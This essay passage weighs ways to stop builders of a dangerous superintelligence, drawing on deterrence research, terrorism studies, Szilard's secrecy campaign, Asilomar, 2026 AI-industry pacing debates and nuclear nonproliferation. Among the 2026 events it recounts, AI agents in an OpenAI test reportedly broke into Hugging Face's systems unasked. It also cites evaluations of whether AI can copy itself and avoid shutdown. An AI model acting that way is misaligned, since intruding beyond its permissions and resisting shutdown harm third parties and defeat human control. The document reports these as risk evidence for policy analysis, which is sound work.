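A government could deter most builders and still fail, because one success may be enough. As before, if each of *N* independent builders has a chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 1%, 100 builders give a 63% chance. If half of them give up, the chance falls to 39%, which is a big improvement but still far from safe. Halving each builder's chance of success instead has almost the same effect.

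The formula assumes that the builders succeed or fail independently, but one discovery might help them all, or one obstacle might stop them all. Suppose either every builder has a 2% chance of success or none can succeed, and the two cases are equally likely. Each builder's chance still averages 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds falls from 63% to 43%.

Bostrom is much less hopeful about reducing the number of dangerous people. He estimates that halving this group, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cut the risk from technologies that make mass destruction easy by only 5 or 10%. The term is part of his vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and making states cooperate.

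He doesn't print the calculation, but his assumptions are enough to reconstruct it. He counts the death of 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people, as devastation. Nobody knows in advance how deadly a new invention would be, so he treats each order of magnitude (factor of ten) as about equally likely, from a million deaths per attacker up to everyone alive. That range covers about four orders of magnitude. If half the attackers give up, each of the others has to kill twice as many people to reach the same total. Doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). Halving the number of attackers therefore prevents devastation only if the invention's deadliness falls in a band 0.3 wide out of four, which has a chance of about 7.5%. With 100 attackers, for example, the chance of devastation would drop from about 72% to 65%.

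This seems to conflict with the fall from 63% to 39%, but that calculation used a chance of exactly 1% for each builder, which is about where the number of builders matters most. If the chance could be anything from 0.001% to 10%, with each order of magnitude equally likely, going from 100 builders to 50 lowers the overall risk from about 31% to 24%. That drop is close to Bostrom's result in percentage points, but it is also nearly a quarter of the risk, so halving the number of builders may be worth the effort even on his assumptions.

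His estimate does not apply to a race between a few powerful developers. He points out that the leader in such a race might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. If four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, persuading two of them to stop cuts the risk from about 19% to about 10%, and the other two may then feel less need to hurry.

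Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate for the residual, even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. That is true if the arrests come after the disaster, but police who always caught perpetrators beforehand would not need to deter them, which is why he turns to preventive policing.

The difficulty of the destructive act also matters. Bostrom imagines an act that takes five semi-skilled people a year. He thinks most cities might survive in a world where such teams can make one small nuclear bomb, but he expects civilization to last only a few years if they can make a germ that kills billions. Superintelligence resembles the germ in that a single success could be enough to end civilization, but nobody has shown that such a small team could build one.

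Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question. The physicist Michael Nielsen calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis: civilization is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own end nearly inevitable, even if policing stays as limited as it is today. Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously. In a friendly world, a few thousand people with apocalyptic wishes would be a matter for the ordinary police.

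### Well-meaning builders and the unilateralist's curse

Large numbers of people are dangerous even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom could take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overrates the benefits. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much. An EA Forum article gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

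Suppose a project is too dangerous, and each of ten laboratories has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe enough. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. If a majority of the ten had to agree first, the chance of the project going ahead would be about 1 in 7,000. Real laboratories read the same papers and may share the same blind spots, so a vote would help less than this.

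Threats should work much better on these builders, who value their freedom and reputations, than on the apocalyptic residual. A licensing rule might help even with light penalties, since it replaces ten separate judgments with one. The EA Forum article also suggests talking to others before acting, or adopting a norm of deferring to the rest of the group.

The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that acting alone is a problem. It points out that people often bring up the curse to stop someone else from acting. Whistleblowers also act alone, and a strong norm of deference would silence them. The objection is weaker where a mistake is irreversible, as it might be with superintelligence.

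### What research on crime shows

In the model, the authorities can discourage a builder by raising either the chance of being stopped or the penalty, but raising the chance usually has a larger effect. Suppose the prize *B* is 100, the penalty *S* is 10 and the chance of being stopped is 10%. Doubling that chance lowers the value of trying by 11, while doubling the penalty lowers it by only 1, because a builder who is stopped loses the prize as well as facing the penalty.

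Durlauf and Nagin compare the likelihood of punishment with its length by holding the expected sentence constant. A 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both give an expected sentence of one year. In the model used here, the 50% chance deters far more, because the offender also loses the prize half the time instead of a tenth of the time.

Research on real offenders mostly agrees. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of what follows. He picks out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

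- In a randomized trial, researchers tested ways of getting people to pay overdue court fines. The threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, worked so well that they called it "the miracle of the cells".
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people convicted of two serious crimes with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people who had been tried for a second such crime but convicted of a lesser one. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
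- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors sent felons caught with guns to federal courts, which gave much longer sentences. This had no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, offenders face adult courts from the age of 18. Records of individual offenders showed almost no drop in crime at that birthday.
- A national survey found that young men thought they were more likely to go to jail for car theft once they legally became adults, by about 5 percentage points. There was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

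Nagin infers that most of a prison sentence's deterrent effect comes from its first months and that extra years add little. In *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes his work, the National Institute of Justice is similarly skeptical that harsher penalties deter crime, because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. It also cites the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that existing research cannot show whether the death penalty raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between its certainty and its severity as a deterrent.

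The evidence on policing is stronger. In September 1944, German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark. Street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. In Minneapolis, where 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police, researchers randomly chose some of the places with the most calls and roughly doubled patrols there. Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13%. Seven of nine evaluations of similar programs found significant reductions, and none of the nine found that much crime had moved nearby.

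Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose presence discourages people from starting, rather than as detectives. He found little evidence that improving investigations after crimes does much to deter people. This is fairly good news for anyone trying to prevent a superintelligence, since there might be no chance to investigate after one is built. But a patrol car deters robbers because they can see it, so to be deterred, the people running a hidden project would have to believe that somebody was watching the things they need.

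Severity may still deter people despite these results. Most of the studies compare long sentences with longer ones, and "the miracle of the cells" depended on the threat of jail. Some economists also argue that researchers miss the effect of severity when they estimate it separately from certainty, because a heavy penalty only matters to someone who expects to be caught. Findings about 18-year-old car thieves are also a poor guide to how a company with a legal department would respond to penalties.

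### Companies

The evidence that companies can be deterred is weak, even though they should be easier to deter than street criminals because they plan ahead and can lose a lot of money. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed research on whether laws, inspections and punishments reduce crimes that companies or their employees commit for the company's benefit, such as price-fixing and illegal pollution. They found 265 eligible studies and calculated 25 average effects for different kinds of measures and offenders. Sixteen of the 25 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

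Punishment alone had no consistent effect. The average correlation between punishment and lawful behavior was 0.03 in eleven studies of individuals and 0.08 in ten studies of companies, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Combinations of several measures had slightly higher correlations, about 0.10 for individuals and 0.11 for companies, which were statistically significant. But a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence, so the true effects may be even smaller.

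Results for regulation, such as inspections, were contradictory. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a significant benefit on average, while eighteen that used correlations found a slight effect in the wrong direction, which could easily be due to chance. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by the same team, used 80 results from 58 studies and found that regulation was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, though the effect was still inconsistent.

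These averages don't establish that companies ignore punishment. Most rest on fewer than ten studies, and some are so imprecise that they are consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection, and that fines are often smaller than the damage done. In the model, a small *d* and a small *S* deter almost nobody. The research therefore reveals little about how an AI company would respond to a penalty that was both likely and ruinous, but it does suggest that passing a law and setting a fine will not be enough.

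The modest success of combined measures fits some experience with street gangs. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police called gang members to meetings and warned them that any serious violence would bring every available legal penalty on the whole gang, including prosecution for unrelated drug dealing. Nagin reports that many cities copied the approach. One such program, in High Point, North Carolina, had dramatic results according to early reports, but later estimates were much more modest.

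### Terrorists

After September 11, 2001, many officials and scholars gave up on deterring terrorists. The 2002 U.S. National Security Strategy stated that traditional deterrence would not work against them. Skeptics argued that terrorists are irrational, don't mind dying and are too hard to find. People make much the same argument about anyone who would deliberately build a dangerous superintelligence.

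A large terrorist attack requires leaders, suppliers, recruiters and financiers, and Trager and Zagorcheva think the skeptics focus too much on the suicide bomber about to attack. Financiers are often less fanatical than the bombers and have more to lose, and so do many of the governments that sponsor terrorism. A doomsday cult that wanted to build a superintelligence would probably also need lenders, landlords and engineers. Most of them would not share its wish to die, and some might not know about it. Fear of discovery can also slow the fanatics, as it did Aum Shinrikyo.

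People who are willing to die for a cause may still be afraid of damaging it. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that governments can therefore threaten a group's political goals instead of its members' lives. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an armed separatist group in the southern Philippines. The Philippine and American governments accommodated some of its local aims, on the understanding that it would lose these gains if it helped al-Qaeda. A government might try something similar with successionists, for instance by allowing open research on machine consciousness for as long as nobody attempts an unapproved superintelligence.

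Bargains of this kind can be fragile. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon, hoping to break the armed group Hezbollah. The bombing did not stop Hezbollah's rocket attacks, but the United States then brokered an agreement that limited the fighting. Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. In the winter of 2005, Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held, but Hezbollah and Israel went to war the following summer. A decade of partial restraint is valuable in an ordinary conflict, but it would be a poor result if a single breach could be fatal.

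Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, accepts that deterring terrorists may be possible in theory, but argues that the policies required would conflict with core American values. Threatening everyone who lends money or computers to a suspicious AI project could also conflict with those values, because many of the lenders would be innocent.

Trager and Zagorcheva also admit that some groups cannot be deterred. If a group is highly motivated and wants the opposite of what the government wants on every point, the two have nothing to bargain over. They thought only parts of al-Qaeda fitted this description from the American point of view. Someone whose sole aim is human extinction would fit it for every government.

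Obstacles still make a difference to such people. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were easier targets than better-protected sites. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the attackers had to settle for less valuable targets, in reply to analysts who concluded that protecting buildings is futile because terrorists will just attack others. This is less reassuring for superintelligence, because a builder may do as much damage by getting past the weakest defense as by getting past the strongest.

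They also warn that a threat may only seem to have worked. A determined group that fears retaliation has reason to stay quiet while it prepares a bigger attack. Waiting is risky for terrorists because the police may find them first, but it could suit a would-be builder of superintelligence much better, because other people's research might make the project cheaper every year.

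## Can would-be builders be talked out of it?

If persuasion worked, it would be a safer way to stop a builder than a threat. A builder who holds back only out of fear may start again once nobody is watching, but one who has come to believe that the project is wrong, or too dangerous, has no reason to. Scientists have several times tried to talk each other out of dangerous work, and have sometimes succeeded.

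### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more, and he soon feared that it could lead to a bomb. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science and thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

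The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the danger more real. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" In March 1939, experiments at Columbia showed that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which could keep a chain reaction going. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed for secrecy. Fermi still thought it was wrong, but he went along with the majority and asked a journal to hold back the group's papers.

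A research group in Washington promised to withhold its future results, and two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he cooperated too.

The plan failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, refused to join. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, and that they might not get money for research on nuclear power unless they published first. They could hardly believe everyone would keep such a pact. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. A mistaken press report also made them think the Americans had already given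 the secret away.

The French team refused to join the plan to withhold fission results, though nearly everyone else had accepted it. In April 1939 the team defeated the plan by publishing its estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The news prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps the Soviet Union, to alert their governments, which began to support nuclear research.

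Szilard did better in 1940, after war had broken out. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded a graduate student to hold back his doctoral thesis. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that, without Turner realizing it, described the easiest route to a bomb. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. But George Pegram, a senior colleague, sided with Szilard, and Fermi kept the result secret. German physicists later made the same measurement incorrectly, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of.

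By the summer, a committee of physicists was checking American papers on fission before publication and holding back the sensitive ones. German troops had recently overrun France, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told the committee's organizer that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

Established scientists lost fairly little by keeping their work secret, because the committee expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates. Younger physicists needed publications to make their names, so Szilard suggested paying them extra. These scientists wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, not to give it up themselves, and Szilard, Fermi and Teller all went on to work on the American one.

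### Giving up the work itself

In 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He quit late that year after learning that the Germans had abandoned their effort. Accounts of the project usually name him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. American security officers suspected him of spying for the Soviet Union, and he had to leave without telling his colleagues why. He moved into medical physics and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

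Rotblat later described why others had stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let someone else decide how to use what they built. The German threat had brought many scientists into the project, but nearly all of them carried on after it disappeared. This gives reason to doubt that a country or company in a race will stop once its rival does.

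Molecular biologists had more success in the 1970s, soon after they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that can cause tumors into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of work with this method, known as recombinant DNA, and researchers appear to have complied.

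In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the experiments under safety rules that depended on the estimated danger. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them in later years as the feared harms failed to appear. The pause delayed certain experiments by some months, and few if any scientists lost their careers over it.

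The 38 scientists who warned against mirror life in December 2024 acted at a much earlier stage. Mirror life would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants that had no defense against them. The scientists said nobody should create such cells. Some of them had been working towards one, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped. A detailed analysis of the risks had changed their minds before any accident happened. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so they were giving up a long-term ambition, and they did not give up related work on mirror-image molecules for medicines.

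The biologists had several advantages. Few people could do the work, many of them knew each other, and the most useful related research could continue. Little money was at stake. The leading AI companies are in a very different position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, raised $81 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

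### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The scientists in these cases mostly came to agree that there was a danger. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shows that people who disagree about the danger of AI can argue for a long time without getting closer. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics. The skeptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

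The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover.

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
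|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Even this small change was not entirely due to the arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each side could also summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle to persuasion.

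The institute also asked which events by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group finding that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant. To illustrate how much a more informative question might matter, they describe a skeptic whose estimate starts at 1%. Bad news would raise it to about 3.4%, and good news would lower it to about 0.4%.

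The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would persuade them. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. Szilard's colleagues behaved similarly. Fermi gave in to a majority, the French might have listened to a more eminent scientist, and Lawrence changed his mind as France was falling.

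This was a small study of what people believed, and it did not test whether anyone would stop building something. Its results may also understate what persuasion can do, because people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the odds. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity justified the same policies as a 25% chance. A builder whose estimate rose from 0.1% to 1% would still look like a skeptic in a survey, but might accept a safety rule they had previously opposed.

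### The calls to slow down

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign, and their companies kept working toward superintelligence.

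Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned on September 8, 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate. He also thought that researchers who saw the dangers clearly carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

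Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. But he stayed, because he believed the company was trying its best. Since Hubinger already believes superintelligence is dangerous, a critic who wanted to change what he does would have to convince him that his work makes a disaster more likely.

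Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. Progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Also, a group of AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Amodei had worried about AI for years, but he too cited recent events rather than a new theoretical argument.

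Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suited them.

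Anthropic has since begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Altman said that OpenAI would also let in evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and safety work. The announcement, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

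These changes require Anthropic to give something up, but they fall far short of giving up superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Meanwhile, progress may have sped up. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

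Critics doubt that companies in a race can set a safe pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was proposing limits for a race that his own company was winning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encourages others to do the same. Amodei hopes rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices, which is more likely if Anthropic is in the lead, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

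Fear of China limits how much persuasion can slow American companies. Amodei wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. In November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than six to twelve months, so a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between about a tenth and a quarter of it. A much longer delay would require persuading governments as well.

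That effort has had mixed results. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council in September, and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control. But President Trump, whose cooperation would matter more than most signatories', rejected any international scheme to govern AI. He had already blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears about the technology, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

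### Reaching the people a project needs

A project may be unable to continue without its engineers, even if its leader won't listen. Many people in the industry are at least willing to discuss limits. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. But signing was much easier than quitting, and the statement did not commit anyone to stop work.

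In October Bengio went further and urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. If enough experts left, or made their departure hard to ignore, they might slow a project down. Coxon's resignation drew wide publicity to the issue just before Amodei's appeal, though Amodei did not give it as a reason for changing his mind. But the most cautious people may leave first. Rotblat's departure did not noticeably slow the Manhattan Project, and it left one fewer scientist inside to argue against using the bomb.

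Employees can also influence a company by choosing where to work. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. He has an obvious motive to believe this, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even so, experts have some power because AI companies compete hard for a limited number of them.

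Staff will have less power over what a company builds if AI takes over more of the research. A company that needs 1,000 engineers has to keep most of them willing to work, but one that needs only 20 can choose people who will never object. Persuading staff is therefore likely to work better now than later.

Appeals to engineers should work best against a project that aims to cause harm, since few engineers would share its goal. Its leaders might have to lie to most of their employees, and anyone who discovered the lie could warn the authorities. But a state can more easily present a dangerous project as national defense, and the scientists at Los Alamos accepted a similar argument.

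### People who want the harm

People who had already tried to kill on a large scale have occasionally been persuaded that they were wrong. Ikuo Hayashi, a heart surgeon, took part in Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack. He turned against the cult only after the attack, when the police had arrested him and separated him from the group. He then confessed and testified against the cult's leader. Because of his remorse, the court sentenced him to life in prison instead of death.

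Terrorism researchers distinguish between deradicalization, in which people give up extreme beliefs, and disengagement, in which they stop taking part in violence but may keep the beliefs. Disengagement would be enough to stop someone from building a superintelligence, at least while it lasted. People leave violent groups for many reasons that have little to do with argument, such as exhaustion, quarrels with other members or the wish to start a family.

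Some of the better evidence on deradicalization comes from Sri Lanka, where the psychologist David Webber and colleagues studied detained members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that the army had defeated in 2009. Detainees who went through a full rehabilitation program, which tried to give them a new sense of purpose, reported less extreme views after a year. This is encouraging, but the detainees had reason to say what their captors wanted to hear. Their side had also just lost a war, and most had fought for a homeland rather than for mass death. There is no comparable study of people who want to end humanity, because researchers have found so few of them.

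Usman Khan was convicted in Britain of planning terrorism and took part in rehabilitation programs in prison and after his release. In November 2019 he killed two people at a London conference about educating prisoners. Even a program that reformed nine out of ten participants would be a weak safeguard if the tenth could build a superintelligence.

A more basic problem is that persuaders must know whom to talk to, and people who plan mass murder usually try to hide it. Their friends and relatives may notice first. Theodore Kaczynski never renounced his views, but his brother David recognized the ideas in his published manifesto and helped the FBI find him. Teaching colleagues and families what to look for may therefore do more good than trying to reason with the would-be destroyer.

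### Warnings that attract builders

A warning about a powerful technology also tells people how powerful it is. Szilard, who had worked hard to keep fission secret, drafted the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes the letter as encouraging the United States to start building an atomic bomb. Szilard and Einstein later pressed for money in a way that the historian William Lanouette likens to blackmail in *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding*. By the spring of 1945, with Germany close to surrender, Szilard was having second thoughts, but the project no longer depended on him.

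Malicious groups can learn from warnings too. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his associates had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Warnings have also drawn well-meaning people into AI. Amodei was already working on AI risks in 2016, and he founded one of the companies now closest to superintelligence because he hoped to reduce them.

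This objection to public warnings is weaker today than it would have been ten years ago. AI companies spend heavily on telling investors and governments how powerful their systems will become, so another warning is unlikely to give a large state or company the idea. Small groups may still learn something, especially from a warning that explains which methods work or which safeguards are easy to get around.

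Szilard tried to warn of the danger without spreading the method. He told the American government that an atomic bomb might be possible, while he and his colleagues kept the carbon measurement and the route to plutonium out of the journals. This helped keep useful knowledge from Germany, but the government he had warned built the bomb and used it.

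## How far did nuclear nonproliferation stop states that wanted the bomb?

The bomb that Szilard had feared and later asked for gave other governments a reason to want their own. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, Britain in 1952 and France in 1960. States with nuclear weapons have tried for decades to keep others from getting them, an effort called nonproliferation. They have used treaties, sanctions, promises of protection, export bans and, a few times, air strikes.

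Most governments that wanted the bomb wanted it for safety or prestige. In that respect they resemble the states and firms that might accept the dangers of superintelligence to avoid falling behind a rival. Their history is therefore much more relevant to those states and firms than to people who want everyone dead.

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and only five more have them today, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. Dozens of other countries have the money and the scientists to build them.

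Historians disagree about what counts as a weapons program, partly because governments keep such programs secret. By most counts, about 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, more than half of them worked seriously towards a bomb, and ten built one.

| Outcome | States |
|---|---|
| Have nuclear weapons today | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea |
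| Built weapons, then dismantled them | South Africa |
| Inherited Soviet weapons, then gave them up | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Explored or pursued weapons but never built any (examples) | Argentina, Brazil, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Sweden, Syria, Taiwan |
| Still in dispute | Iran |

About two-thirds of the states that considered the bomb never built one, but outside pressure doesn't explain all of these cases. Sweden, for example, gave up largely because its own politicians and officers came to doubt that the bomb was worth the cost. Kennedy was also giving a warning, not a careful forecast, so comparing his numbers with the real ones is a poor way to measure what nonproliferation achieved.

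### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members. It lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, though they must negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that its nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea is the only member that has left.

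CSIS says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. This is slightly generous, since American intelligence suspected in the 1990s that North Korea had made enough plutonium for one or two bombs while still a member. Even with that exception, the record looks impressive.

Skeptics reply that most of the states that signed the treaty, such as Ireland, didn't want the bomb anyway. To measure the treaty's effect, researchers would need to know which members joined willingly and which joined under pressure while still hoping for a bomb, but governments that still want a bomb have good reason to hide it. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek the bomb, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

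CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains how the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in each year, from what was known about it. They then paired very similar countries, one that had joined and one that had not. If the estimates capture how much each government wanted a bomb, any remaining difference between the two countries should be due to the treaty.

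Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% inside it. Their method can't correct for a government's hidden wish for the bomb, but they calculated that such hidden factors would have to be quite large to reverse the result. This is the best statistical evidence available, and it suggests that the treaty restrains some of its members.

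Inspections probably account for part of the restraint, because they make cheating riskier. Companies that run nuclear power plants also have a reason to want their government to comply, since they could lose their foreign suppliers if it didn't. And the treaty can outlast the government that signed it. A new leader who wants a bomb has to either throw out the inspectors, which would alert every rival, or run a secret program.

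Some leaders pursued a bomb in secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member in good standing, had been working on one for years, and experts later concluded that it might have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA, which had concentrated on sites that governments declared, began to look for undeclared ones too, and in 1997 it approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. But it still largely missed a reactor that Syria was building in the desert until Israel bombed it in 2007.

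The NPT has no enforcement body of its own. Inspectors can report a suspected violation, but other governments have to decide whether to act.

### Sanctions and alliances

Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions have a poor reputation because people judge them by the wrong countries, such as North Korea and Pakistan, which built bombs in spite of them. A government that fears sanctions enough will never start a weapons program, so it is never sanctioned. Most governments that are sanctioned had already decided to endure sanctions.

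Congress made the American threat of sanctions believable in the late 1970s by passing laws that cut off aid to countries that traded in equipment for making bomb fuel without accepting full inspections. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have failed to halt programs already under way but have kept other states from starting one. This fits the simple model of a builder's choice, in which threats become less effective once a builder has paid most of the costs.

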